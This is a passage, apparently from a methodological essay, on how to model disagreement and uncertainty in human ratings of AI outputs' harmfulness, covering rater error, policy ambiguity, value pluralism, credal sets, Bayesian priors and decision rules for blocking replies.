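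In this study, Inoshita and Ueno also tested whether epistemic uncertainty is reducible in practice. If it marks gaps in a model's knowledge, labelling the comments where it is highest should improve the model faster than labelling random ones. They added 500 labelled comments in each of twenty rounds. Random selection led to an accuracy of about 45% in all three runs, while selection by epistemic uncertainty led to 30%, 8% and 20%. They attribute the lower accuracy to the selection method, which concentrated on rare emotions. This is plausible, because a measure can be right about individual comments and still select an unbalanced training set. But a developer who used epistemic uncertainty to decide which comments to buy more ratings for would have ended up with a less accurate model than one who chose at random.

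### A test for harm ratings

None of these experiments used ratings of whether an AI model's output is harmful. The datasets of hate speech and offensive language come closest, but they contain posts by people, and the raters were not applying a developer's safety policy to a chatbot's reply.

A convincing test would check each component against evidence that its training did not include, as the study of faces did. The test could compare aleatoric uncertainty with the share of dissenting raters in a large new panel, using outputs on topics where the model never had disagreement labels. It should compare epistemic uncertainty with the distance between the predicted share and the panel's share, not with whether the model got the majority label right.

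The test should also vary one kind of uncertainty while holding the other fixed. A developer could remove all medical conversations from the training data and then put them back in stages. The credal sets for medical conversations should start out wider than those for other topics and narrow as the data return. The model's estimate of how much people disagree may become more accurate, but it should not steadily rise or fall just because there are more data. The developer could also do the reverse by comparing topics that have equally many training examples but different amounts of disagreement. The sets for these topics should differ in position but not much in width.

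DICES-350 has enough raters for this but few conversations. If the developer keeps 100 of them for testing, a correlation measured on those 100 has a standard error of up to about 0.1, which is probably too large to tell 0.66 from 0.59. DICES-990 has almost three times as many conversations and still enough raters for each, so it would be the better dataset to start with.

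## Whether the disagreement counted as irreducible can be reduced

A large panel's split is a reasonable standard for aleatoric uncertainty if more ratings would not remove it. But agreement can still increase if the developer discards careless ratings, rewrites the policy, shows raters more context, lets them discuss the case or asks the same people again.

Greater agreement means less uncertainty only if θ is still the same quantity. θ, the unsafe share, is defined for a particular population, output and set of instructions. Suppose 40% of people call a reply unsafe, the developer adds a sentence to the policy, and the share falls to 5%. The variance of a vote drops from 0.24 to about 0.05, but nobody has learned anything about the old share, which would presumably return to 40% if the developer deleted the sentence.

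### Correcting errors

Quality control that removes labelling slips improves the estimate of θ if θ describes people's considered judgements. It changes the quantity being estimated if θ describes the labels people would actually give, slips included.

To find out how much disagreement comes from error, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, sorted disagreements by hand. Their dataset contains Reddit comments in six languages. Three raters per language said whether each comment might be toxic and, if so, what it implied and about whom. For the sorting, the English raters, who were experts, went back to 47 comments on which they had agreed about toxicity but often not about the details. They corrected their own mistakes with the others' answers in view, and then put each disagreement into one of five categories:

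- error by one or more raters;
- orthogonal, when the different answers are all correct;
- conditional, when the disagreement only follows from an earlier one;
- subjective, when it comes from a difference in perspective;
- disjunct, when none of these fits.

One orthogonal case is a comment about the 2023 earthquake in Turkey. One rater recorded that it described harm to Turkish Muslims, the others recorded that it criticised President Erdogan or his government, and both descriptions were correct.

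Depending on the question, all three raters gave the same answer for 34% to 82% of the comments. Errors alone explained the disagreement on another 2% to 21%. With errors corrected and orthogonal answers counted as agreement, the raters agreed on at least 72% of the comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective. Agreement on the implied message as a whole was lower, rising from 4% to only 43%.

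The raters judged their own disagreements and may have been too ready to call a colleague's answer valid. The exercise also leaves out the disagreement that θ describes, because the raters had already agreed that these comments were toxic. Across all the English comments, agreement on whether a comment was toxic was only fair, with a kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested for error in a different way. It used HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each of about 20,000 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. Raters disagreed on 950 posts in the test set, and on 405 of these they were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". If carelessness caused these disagreements, raters who chose different labels should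 have highlighted different words.

Raters who disagreed on a label had mostly marked overlapping words. The researchers measured each pair's overlap by dividing the number of words both raters had marked by the number either had marked. The overlap was at least 0.3 for 73.1% of the pairs that disagreed, and some of these pairs had marked exactly the same words. It averaged 0.586 for raters who chose different labels and 0.568 for raters who chose the same one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

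Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that raters saw the same evidence but drew the line between offence and hatred in different places. The raters marked the same words, which is good evidence that they didn't simply miss the relevant ones. But a rater who misunderstood the definition of hate speech would have marked those words too, as would one who understood it and disagreed with it. The researchers concede that with three raters per post, a two-to-one split could still be one person's misreading.

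### Inferring each rater's rules

Asking raters to explain every label is expensive, and people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues, who distinguish rater error, policy ambiguity and value pluralism, therefore try to infer each rater's rules from the labels alone. Their annotator policy models work in four steps:

1. A language model goes through a safety dataset called BeaverTails and lists words and phrases that are relevant to safety. Merging similar entries leaves 483 concepts, such as "ammunition".
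2. A second model decides which concepts each text contains, about ten on average. The concepts record what a text mentions, not whether it is harmful.
3. For each rater, a simple model learns which concepts lead to the label "unsafe". One version adds up weights that can never be negative. The other learns rules such as "unsafe if A and B both occur, or if C occurs". Both treat a text as safe unless something counts against it.
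4. Researchers compare two raters' models to find rules that only one of them follows.

The researchers first tested the method on five language models acting as raters. Each pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the BeaverTails texts. Accuracy on BeaverTails ranged from 71% to 83% and was over 80% for only three of the five raters, although the paper's summary gives a figure of over 80%. For one rater, the learned rules identified only 47% of the texts that the rater had called unsafe.

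The researchers ran two further tests to check whether the rules were correct. In the first, they told one copy of a language model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the policy models recovered the difference from the two copies' labels. In the second, they had a language model edit unsafe texts to remove the concepts that a policy model had relied on. The rater's new label matched the policy model's prediction for most of the edited texts, although some edits merely added a disclaimer.

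They then fitted models to the human raters of DICES-350 and compared each one with a model of the experts' labels. Three patterns stood out:

- Some raters said "unsafe" when the user had written something harmful and the chatbot had replied safely. The instructions asked about the chatbot's reply alone, so Oesterling and colleagues count this as rater error.
- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The policy did not say whether this was good enough, so they count it as policy ambiguity.
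- Some objected to follow-up questions that invited the user to say more about a harmful topic. They count this as ambiguity too.

To look for value pluralism, the researchers fitted models to the majority labels of demographic groups. The model for Millennials, unlike the one for older raters, had a rule against replies that respond kindly to a false claim and then change the subject. This rule applied to a conversation in which the user insisted that the Earth is flat and the chatbot ended up asking about Mount Everest. Raters with a college degree were more likely to object to a reply that recommended tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice.

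The paper therefore treats changing the subject as a case of both policy ambiguity and value pluralism. Oesterling and colleagues admit that the boundary between the two is blurry. Their example is a rule that a model should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", which nobody can make precise without deciding whose understanding of equality counts.

Error is also hard to distinguish from the other two causes. A rater who thinks any friendly reply to a racist user is unsafe may produce much the same labels as one who mistakenly judges the user's message instead of the reply. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show what raters disagree about, but not why. They have not yet tested whether a policy revised based on these findings would make raters agree more.

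### Clearer rules and more context

A clearer policy can reduce disagreement without changing what raters find harmful. If the developer writes that changing the subject is acceptable, raters who find it harmful may follow the rule and vote "safe". The new votes then estimate a different label distribution, which depends on the new instructions. This is the right distribution for learning how people apply the policy, but not for learning what they find harmful.

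There is little evidence on how much disagreement remains after a policy is clarified. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency* (2026), annotators labelled about 50 pilot samples, and the team revised the guidelines to resolve the unclear cases. Five people then labelled each item independently. All five gave different labels for only about 1% of items, and the paper concludes from this that the remaining disagreement was not due to unclear guidelines. But a rule with two readings would divide five people between two labels, so the 1% figure would not include that disagreement. A better test would randomly assign the old guidelines to half the raters and the new guidelines to the other half.

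Giving raters more context changes what they are judging. For instance, a remark that looks like a threat may turn out to be a line from a film. If the reader will also have the context, the share of raters who judge the output harmful with context is the one that matters. But if a guardrail model has to classify the output without it, the share without context still describes how people would judge what the model is given.

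In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested how context affects toxicity ratings of online comments. Their rating tool separately measures how uncertain each person is (ambiguity) and how much people differ from one another (disagreement). For the most ambiguous tenth of the comments, adding context reduced ambiguity by 25.7%. For the most disputed tenth, new guidelines from a group discussion reduced disagreement by 11.2%. These figures may be too high, because comments picked for extreme scores tend to score closer to average the second time anyway.

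When Chen and Zhang added context to all the comments, disagreement rose by 3.54%. This small increase shows that information can make individuals more certain and the group more divided. Perhaps some people had been giving cautious ratings in the middle of the scale and then moved in opposite directions. In a simulation, choosing a remedy to suit each comment reduced both kinds of uncertainty on average among the comments that received a remedy. The reduction was not statistically significant when the average included comments left alone.

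Raters still disagree about difficult cases even when they think explicitly about what the user wants. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) selected 1,275 prompts that a classifier had trouble classifying as safe or harmful. Annotators wrote down what they thought the user was trying to do and then rated the harm. On the 225 prompts with more than one annotator, agreement on safe versus harmful was moderate, with a kappa of 0.55. The new labels matched the dataset's original ones for only 72% of all prompts. No comparison group rated the same prompts without writing down an intent, so the study cannot show how much of the change was due to that step. The intent was also each annotator's own guess, so annotators who guessed differently were in effect judging different requests.

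### Discussion, experts and casting votes

Discussion among raters can have a much larger effect. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), people who knew Myanmar's politics labelled social media posts in pairs and met to give each other feedback. Average agreement within pairs rose from 68.75% to 93% by the fourth round. Some of this increase may come from practice, and percentage agreement can be misleading when hate speech is rare. In the paper's example, a rater who labels all 100 posts harmless agrees on 99 of them with a colleague who found the single hateful one.

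Raters who reach agreement through discussion may no longer represent the population they came from. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators all agreed on 62% of the items about whether stigma was present. In the next round, a new annotator worked with two of them, and all three agreed on 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. If θ is meant to describe the public, the newcomer's votes may be better evidence of θ than the agreement of the other two.

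A developer also can't count on experts to agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated responses for a safety test of AI in mental health. The reliability coefficient, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when they agree no better than chance, was below 0.40 for every aspect they rated and only 0.087 for boundaries and ethical disclaimers. The experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes cases. The paper attributes this to different clinical principles and different views of what an AI system should be doing, rather than to carelessness.

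Many benchmarks let one more person decide. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, two annotators discuss their disagreements in the first stages, and a senior researcher settles the rest. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) had people with disabilities judge whether chatbot replies were harmful to disabled users. The two people assigned to each reply disagreed on 143 of 525. A fifth rater, an expert in provoking harmful output, called 57 of these harmful and 86 safe.

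The finished dataset has one label for every reply, which hides the disagreement. But the fifth rater's decisions don't show that a larger group would have agreed with them. Those decisions also affect the results. Including the disputed replies raises the share counted as harmful to 23.6%, from 17.5% among the replies the pairs agreed on. Disputes were most common over replies that denied people's rights or gave advice about disabled people's identity, where a tie-breaking vote is least likely to settle what counts as harm.

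### Knowing who the rater is

Learning something about the next rater can also reduce uncertainty about their vote. The population's label distribution stays the same, but the prediction uses a narrower one. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) measured how much such information helps in *PLURIHARMS*. They had 100 people in the United States each rate 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). The prompts were requests to an AI model rather than its replies, and the researchers deliberately chose many borderline ones.

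The researchers fitted regression models and reported the share of the variance in the ratings that different kinds of information explained:

| Information | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Features of the prompt, such as the type of harm | 0.273 |
| Raters' traits | 0.023 |
| Raters' traits and combinations of traits | 0.069 |

The traits included age, education, politics, experience of online abuse, moral values and empathy. People who had seen more toxicity online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones.

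Prompt features account for 27.3% of the variance, but this share reflects why some prompts receive higher ratings than others, not why two people rate the same prompt differently. Disagreement about the same prompt can therefore account for at most the remaining 72.7%. Raters' traits then explain at least about 3% of that disagreement, and traits and their combinations together explain at least about 9%. These shares are still small, consistent with the modest effect of demographics in DICES-350.

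The rest of the disagreement may still be reducible, because a regression captures only what its chosen variables explain in the form the researchers gave it. Li and colleagues also tested this more directly by showing GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts and having it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 points when it was shown the average ratings of all 100 people instead.

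A person's own past ratings thus cut the error by almost a quarter. Some of this improvement may come from learning how people use the scale, for instance that a certain rater never goes above 70, but it does show that part of what the traits left unexplained is stable and predictable. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) found similar stability in people's ratings of emotional situations. How each person's ratings differed from everyone else's in one half of the data had a correlation of 0.66 with how they differed in the other half, compared with about zero when raters were randomly swapped.

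### Asking the same person twice

The remaining 19.6 points could reflect opinions that GPT-4.1 failed to learn or raters who would answer differently on another day. Asking the same raters again after a delay would help distinguish these explanations, because it shows how much of the variance lies within individuals, though it doesn't change the label distribution.

Let *q* be the chance that a particular rater says "unsafe" each time they judge an output afresh. The unsafe share θ is the average of *q* over the population, and the law of total variance splits the variance of a vote into variation within raters and variation between them:

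θ(1 − θ) = E[q(1 − q)] + Var(q).

A rater asked twice gives two different answers with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), so the first term on the right is half the share of raters who change their answer. Suppose θ is 0.6 and 10% of raters change. Then 0.05 of the total variance of 0.24 lies within raters and 0.19 between them. If every rater had a *q* of 0.6, 48% would change, and all 0.24 would lie within raters. The votes from a single round would look the same in both cases. Raters who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are.

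Researchers seldom collect the necessary data. *Consistency is Key* (2023) reviewed studies of language data and found that they rarely report how well raters agree with themselves. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, note that most work in the field assumes labels are stable over time, although people's judgements seldom are. Yet *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) argues that a rater's self-consistency is an especially useful check where raters can reasonably disagree with one another.

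Existing results vary a good deal. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth* (2021), five members of a research team labelled toxic texts, and those using the simplest form gave similar texts the same label 91% of the time. The team warns against drawing statistical conclusions from so few people. Outside harm ratings, people in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated some pairs of language-model responses again after a substantial delay, and their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale.

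Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found much less consistency in two datasets used in AI safety research. One was PRISM, which contains people's scores for chatbots' replies. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, in which the user writes "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help. The researchers doubt that this person had any opinion to report. They found 44 such cases, in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 of these cases reflected no real attitude, and that people had made up their minds on the spot in another 14.

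The other dataset was PluriHarms, in which nobody rated the same prompt twice but some prompts were very similar. The researchers considered three pairs of prompts equivalent in meaning. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to increase the reactor's power while suppressing automatic shutdown. Comparing ratings of similar prompts is a harder test of consistency than repeating a prompt, since a rater may have seen a difference that the researchers did not.

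The less consistent half of the raters in PluriHarms were also more lenient, giving harm ratings 13 points lower on average than the other half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts.

They read this as a sign that current practice mistakes noise for values. Part of it has a less worrying explanation. Someone who rates nearly everything dangerous close to 100 has much less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the whole scale. Removing raters who use the whole scale would then discard a more lenient view of harm along with the noise, and the remaining votes would represent a stricter population.

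Repeating the ratings also cannot distinguish the three causes of disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people who steadily apply their own interpretation of a criterion will pass every consistency test. A rater who always judges the user's message instead of the reply would look as reliable as one with firm moral views.

### One share, several causes

*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) gives an example in which all three causes are plausible. In an online comment, someone objects to men who call their girlfriends derogatory names, and quotes the names. Three raters found the comment inoffensive and two found it offensive. The two may have reacted to the names without taking in the sentence, thought that the instructions covered quoted words, or believed that repeating such words does harm regardless of the writer's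 purpose.

Suppose a very large panel rates a chatbot's reply of this kind, and exactly 40% call it unsafe. The table shows what would happen if that 40% all had the same reason and everyone understood and followed any new instructions.

| Why 40% say "unsafe" | What the developer does | Unsafe share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| They judged the user's message, not the reply | Explains the task again | 0 |
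| They think the policy forbids quoted insults | States whether it does | 0 or 1, depending on the decision |
| They think repeating insults is harmful | Asks again for their own view | 0.4 |

Before the developer does anything, the credal set is the single point 0.4 in all three cases. On the standard reading, this means a lot of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. But in the first case, explaining the task better removes the disagreement. Real panels probably contain people of each kind, and the share of votes does not show how many of each.

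A credal set over the labels cannot represent this information, because its members are distributions over only "safe" and "unsafe". Widening the set would not help, since the interval from 0 to 1 cannot distinguish a case that the policy leaves open from a reply that nobody has rated. Better prediction of disagreement would not help either. Zhang and Çöltekin trained models to predict how much a text's ratings would vary, and the correlations with the actual variance were at best 0.31 to 0.45 across three datasets. Even a model with a correlation of 1 would predict only how much people differ, not what would make them agree.

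### A model that can record the causes

A defender of credal sets can reply that the problem is with the labels, not with imprecise probability, since a credal set need not be limited to distributions over two labels. Its members could be larger models that give the probability that a particular rater calls an output unsafe, under a particular wording of the policy and on a particular occasion. Changes between occasions would then appear as variation within raters, ambiguity as sensitivity to the wording, and stable differences in values as differences between raters that persist under every wording. The size of the set would reflect how little we know about each of these.

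This reply is sound but limited. Ghafouri and colleagues consider a similar suggestion, that researchers could account for inconsistent ratings with richer models of noise. They answer that a response with no opinion behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording. That is true, but a model that distinguishes the two would make such treatment possible. Collecting the data needed to fit that model is the harder problem.

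Telling a classifier which rater gave each label does not help much on its own. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a classifier with a separate output for each of 106 raters who had labelled at least 50 posts. On disputed posts it matched the majority label 54.5% of the time, compared with 57.9% for an ordinary classifier trained on majority labels. The comparison is a little unfair, because they averaged the 106 outputs into one prediction, which discarded the predicted differences between raters. But 50 posts is also very little data for learning where a rater draws the line between offence and hatred.

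To fit the larger model, a developer would need several kinds of data:

- many outputs rated by the same people, to estimate differences between raters;
- some outputs that the same people rate again after a delay, to estimate changes between occasions;
- at least two wordings of the policy, assigned to raters at random, to estimate the effect of the wording;
- some outputs with an undisputed answer, to find raters who have misunderstood the task.

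DICES-350 and PluriHarms provide the first kind, since every rater judged every item. Neither compares different wordings of the policy.

A study of a subset of outputs would be feasible. With 50 outputs, two wordings, 100 raters for each wording and two rounds, a developer would need 20,000 ratings, a little under half of the 43,050 that the DICES-350 team collected before removing any raters. For each output, the estimated effect of the wording in one round would have a standard error of about 0.07. If 10% of people change their answer between rounds, the estimate of that percentage would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

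Even these data would not fully separate ambiguity from pluralism, because people who dislike a rule may follow it anyway. The developer can separate them further by asking raters both whether each output breaks the policy and whether they personally consider it harmful. If a clearer wording brings agreement on the first question while answers to the second stay at 60–40, the new wording has resolved an ambiguity in the policy but not the raters' disagreement about harm.

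## What an interval changes in a decision, and whether a single prior would do

Separating the two uncertainties is useful if a developer would respond to them differently, by buying more ratings when an interval is wide and taking the case to the people who write the policy when it is narrow and near an even split. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* proposes a similar scheme of collecting data when epistemic uncertainty is high, asking for human review when aleatoric uncertainty is high, and abstaining when both are high. In *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025) built image classifiers that abstain when total uncertainty is too high and report which kind is excessive.

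Human review is poorly suited to resolving disagreement, though. A hundred people have already reviewed output B, and one more would only add another vote. The case has to go to someone who can change the policy or offer a new option, such as a warning that lets users decide whether to read the reply.

Both schemes also look only at how much uncertainty there is. Whether it matters depends on the decision and on what mistakes cost.

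### The cost of blocking

Suppose a developer must either show a reply or block it. Showing it has a cost for each user who would call it unsafe, and blocking it has a cost for each user who would have found it acceptable. (These are costs of objections, not of injuries, which θ may say little about.) If showing the reply to someone who objects costs *c* times as much as a wrongful block, the expected loss per user is *c*θ for showing and 1 − θ for blocking. Blocking is better when

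θ > 1 / (1 + *c*).

If missing a harm is four times as bad as a wrongful block, the cut-off for blocking is 0.2. Output A's interval from the imprecise Dirichlet model, [0.43, 0.71], lies entirely above this, so the developer should block A without buying more ratings. If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. B's interval, [0.59, 0.61], is still above it, but A's interval contains it. The width of A's interval therefore gives the developer a reason to buy more ratings only when the errors are equally bad.

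The relative-likelihood intervals lead to the same conclusions, but only narrowly. A's interval starts at 0.201 and B's at 0.503, so a slightly lower relative-likelihood threshold would leave both cases undecided.

### Decision rules for an open case

With equal costs, the expected losses for A are:

| Act | Lowest expected loss | Highest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Show | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Block | 0.29 | 0.57 |

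*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for such cases. Interval dominance rejects an act only if its lowest expected loss is above another act's highest. Here the ranges overlap, so both acts remain. E-admissibility keeps every act that is best for at least one distribution in the credal set. Showing A is best if θ is below 0.5 and blocking it is best if θ is above 0.5, so both acts remain again. Γ-maximin picks the act with the best worst case, which is blocking, because its highest expected loss is 0.57, compared with 0.71 for showing A.

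Γ-maximin has the advantage of nearly always giving an answer, but it gives one even when there is no evidence. For a reply that nobody has rated, θ could be anything from 0 to 1. If showing a harmful reply is four times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the worst-case loss is 4 for showing the reply and 1 for blocking it. The rule would therefore block every unrated reply.

Γ-maximin can also choose an act that is not the best for any value of θ. Suppose the developer can refer A to a specialist team at a fixed loss of 0.52. Γ-maximin then chooses referral, because 0.52 is less than 0.57. But showing A has an expected loss below 0.5 if θ is below 0.5, and blocking A does if θ is above 0.5. Tossing a coin to choose between the two has an expected loss of 0.5 whatever θ is. Troffaes gives a similar example with six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. Γ-maximin selects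 a bet that pays 2.35 either way, although no probability in that range makes it the best. E-admissibility keeps three other bets, and interval dominance keeps five of the six.

E-admissibility fits the purpose of a credal set better because it shows when the evidence does not settle a decision. A developer could use it to find outputs that need more ratings, and use Γ-maximin to decide how to handle those outputs in the meantime.

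### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian would object that a single prior is enough. With a uniform prior, the expected value of θ for output A is 4/7, or about 0.57, so the developer should block it if wrongly blocking and wrongly allowing it are equally bad. The expected losses depend only on this average, so the decision needs no special rule.

A single prior also separates the two uncertainties. After the votes, the Bayesian has a whole distribution over θ. By the law of total variance, the variance of the next vote is the expected value of θ(1 − θ), which measures disagreement, plus the variance of θ, which measures ignorance:

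| Output | Expected θ | Disagreement | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | 0.214 | 0.031 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.238 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.86 | 0.107 | 0.015 |

A and B have similar amounts of disagreement, but ignorance about A is about thirteen times as great as ignorance about B. This split has the same difficulties as the others over what θ means and who the raters are, but it fits the standard reading of a credal set.

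The distribution can also put a price on further ratings. At equal costs, blocking A has an expected loss of 0.43 per user. More votes reduce this if they might change the decision:

| Further votes on A | Expected saving per user |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.055 |
| 50 | 0.076 |
| Enough to know θ exactly | 0.085 |

One more vote would not improve the decision, because even a "safe" vote would only tie the count at three to three, where blocking is still as good as showing. If each mistake costs a dollar and each rating 50 cents, fifty more ratings pay for themselves once the reply, or close copies of it, would reach about 330 users. Even knowing θ exactly would save less than 0.001 per user for B. For A, it would save only about 0.004 per user if missing a harm cost four times as much as a wrongful block.

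A credal set doesn't give a single value for information. Under the imprecise Dirichlet model with *s* = 2, knowing θ exactly for A is worth between 0.02 and about 0.15, depending on the prior, so the developer may need another rule to decide whether to buy ratings.

Hierarchical models strengthen the Bayesian case. They estimate the prior from other outputs, so the estimate for an output with five votes also uses information from thousands of others. About a third of the ratings in DICES-350 were "unsafe". Suppose a hierarchical model fitted to similar data gives a prior with an average of 1/3 and the weight of six votes. The expected θ for A is then (3 + 2)/(5 + 6), or 0.45, and the developer should show A. The same prior lowers B's expected θ only to 0.58, because B has a hundred votes.

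This prior is better justified than a uniform one if A resembles the other outputs, which it may not if it comes from a new kind of attack. To decide how much weight to give the prior, the developer again needs several ratings for at least some of the other outputs.

A single forecast is also easier to check than an interval. A strictly proper scoring rule grades forecasts so that people expect their best score only if they report what they really believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that no rule that grades imprecise probabilities with a single number can have this property. A developer can therefore use a strictly proper rule to compare two models' predictions of the next vote, but has no equally good way to compare their intervals.

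### Two bets on rain

The best-known argument against imprecise probabilities concerns decisions made one after another. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone who is offered two bets in quick succession. The first loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the second swaps these payoffs. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5, so it is irrational to refuse both.

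Anyone with a single probability of rain will accept at least one of the bets. But if the probability is the interval from 10% to 80%, the expected gain is between −$5 and $12.50 for the first bet and between −$7.50 and $10 for the second. E-admissibility makes each bet optional, so a person who follows it may refuse both.

Something similar can happen with harm ratings. Suppose the developer has two apps with the same users, a homework helper and a fiction-writing tool, and θ for output A is the same in both. The costs per user, in cents, are:

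| App | Showing A to someone who objects | Blocking A for someone who doesn't | Block if θ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework helper | 55 | 45 | 0.45 |
| Fiction tool | 35 | 65 | 0.65 |

A's interval includes both cut-offs, so E-admissibility allows either act in either app. A team that decides one app at a time could therefore show A in the homework helper and block it in the fiction tool. Doing the reverse would save 20 cents per user whatever θ is.

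Elga considers several ways to repair the permissive rules. One is to bet as if the probability were the midpoint of the interval, 45%. But this yields exact betting odds, and if the evidence can justify those, it is hard to see why it could not justify an exact probability. Another is to require anyone who refuses the first bet to accept the second. Elga replies that for someone who cares only about money, the second bet offers the same prospects whether or not the first was offered, so refusing the first should make no difference.

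Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend Γ-maximin against this argument, and Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepts that the argument does not defeat the rule. Someone who follows the rule and thinks ahead will see that if they accept the first bet, they will also accept the second and be sure to gain, while if they refuse the first, they will refuse both. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue more generally that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bradley and Steele defend even rules that permit refusing both bets.

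For a developer, the argument mainly shows the risk of applying a permissive rule to one case at a time. Elga's objection to plans concerns a perfectly rational person who reconsiders each choice as it comes, but a company can compare all four combinations for its two apps at once, reject the one that is worse for every θ, and write the result into its policy.

### Evidence that widens the interval

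Another objection is that learning something can make a credal set wider, which philosophers call dilation. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a puzzle by Roger White in which this happens with a coin toss, and it can also happen with harm ratings. Suppose a rater from a well-studied population has exactly a 50% chance of calling an output unsafe. A second rater, who judges independently, comes from a population that nobody has studied, so their chance of saying "unsafe" could be anything from 0% to 100%. If we then learn only that the two gave the same label, the probability that the first rater said "unsafe" could also be anything from 0% to 100%.

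The match is strong evidence that the first rater said "unsafe" if the second rater was very likely to say "unsafe", and that the first rater said "safe" if the second was very likely to say "safe". Because we don't know which the second rater was likely to say, our probability that the first rater said "unsafe" widens from 0.5 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. It would widen just as much if we learned that the labels differed.

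Under Γ-maximin, it can be worth accepting a loss to avoid such information. Suppose the developer loses 1 for a wrong guess about the first rater's vote and 0.6 for declining to guess. Before learning whether the labels match, the developer would guess, with an expected loss of 0.5. Afterwards, either guess has a worst-case loss of 1, so the developer would decline and lose 0.6. A developer who foresees this should accept a loss of up to 0.1 to avoid finding out. Elga's errata mention this kind of result as a drawback of the rule. Someone with a single prior never expects to do worse by looking at free information before deciding.

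Defenders reply that each distribution in the set responds sensibly to the evidence, and that the distributions disagree because nobody knows what the match means. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that similar losses of opinion occur in a much broader class of theories. Dilation is also unlikely to trouble a developer who only counts votes, since every vote narrows the imprecise Dirichlet model's interval for the next one. But dilation does show that a set's width doesn't always measure how much evidence there is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia acknowledges. Learning about the match gave us more information, yet it turned our exact probability into an interval.

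### Starting from ignorance

Some credal sets give an interval that no amount of data can narrow. Suppose the set for output B includes every beta prior, whatever its weight. One of them is equivalent to a million imaginary "safe" votes, and after B's hundred real votes it still gives a 0.00006 chance that the next vote is "unsafe". Another, equivalent to a million imaginary "unsafe" votes, gives 0.99996. Because the set has no limit on how heavy a prior can be, the interval stays at 0 to 1.

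Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, calls this belief inertia and traces it to the stubborn priors. Removing priors that start near 0 or 1 is not enough, as Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, had pointed out, because a heavy prior that starts at 0.3 also hardly moves. Limiting the priors' weight does solve the problem, and the imprecise Dirichlet model does this by fixing *s*. (It can still get stuck if votes may misreport what raters think.)

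A Bayesian can object, as Cattaneo does, that choosing *s* is no less arbitrary than choosing a prior. Bradley thinks the choice of *s* depends on how much risk a person will take in drawing conclusions, and that demanding one correct value would be too strict. The limits of an interval are also as exact as a single probability, so if five votes can't justify 0.57, it is unclear how they justify 0.43 and 0.71. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the pragmatic answer that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its use requires.

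### Whether five votes justify one prior

The main argument for imprecision is that five votes give no reason to prefer one prior to another. Treating all possibilities alike does not pick out a single prior, because the result depends on how we describe the possibilities. Bradley uses an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which a factory makes cubes with sides of up to two metres. If we treat all side lengths alike, the chance that the next cube's sides are at most one metre is 1/2. If we treat all face areas alike, the chance of the same event is 1/4.

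The list of labels poses the same problem for harm ratings as the list of colours did for Walley's marbles. Bradley shows that no single prior can both avoid this problem and treat all labels alike, but that the imprecise Dirichlet model can for any *s*. Using the model means accepting a weaker standard of rational betting, under which a person may decline both sides of a bet.

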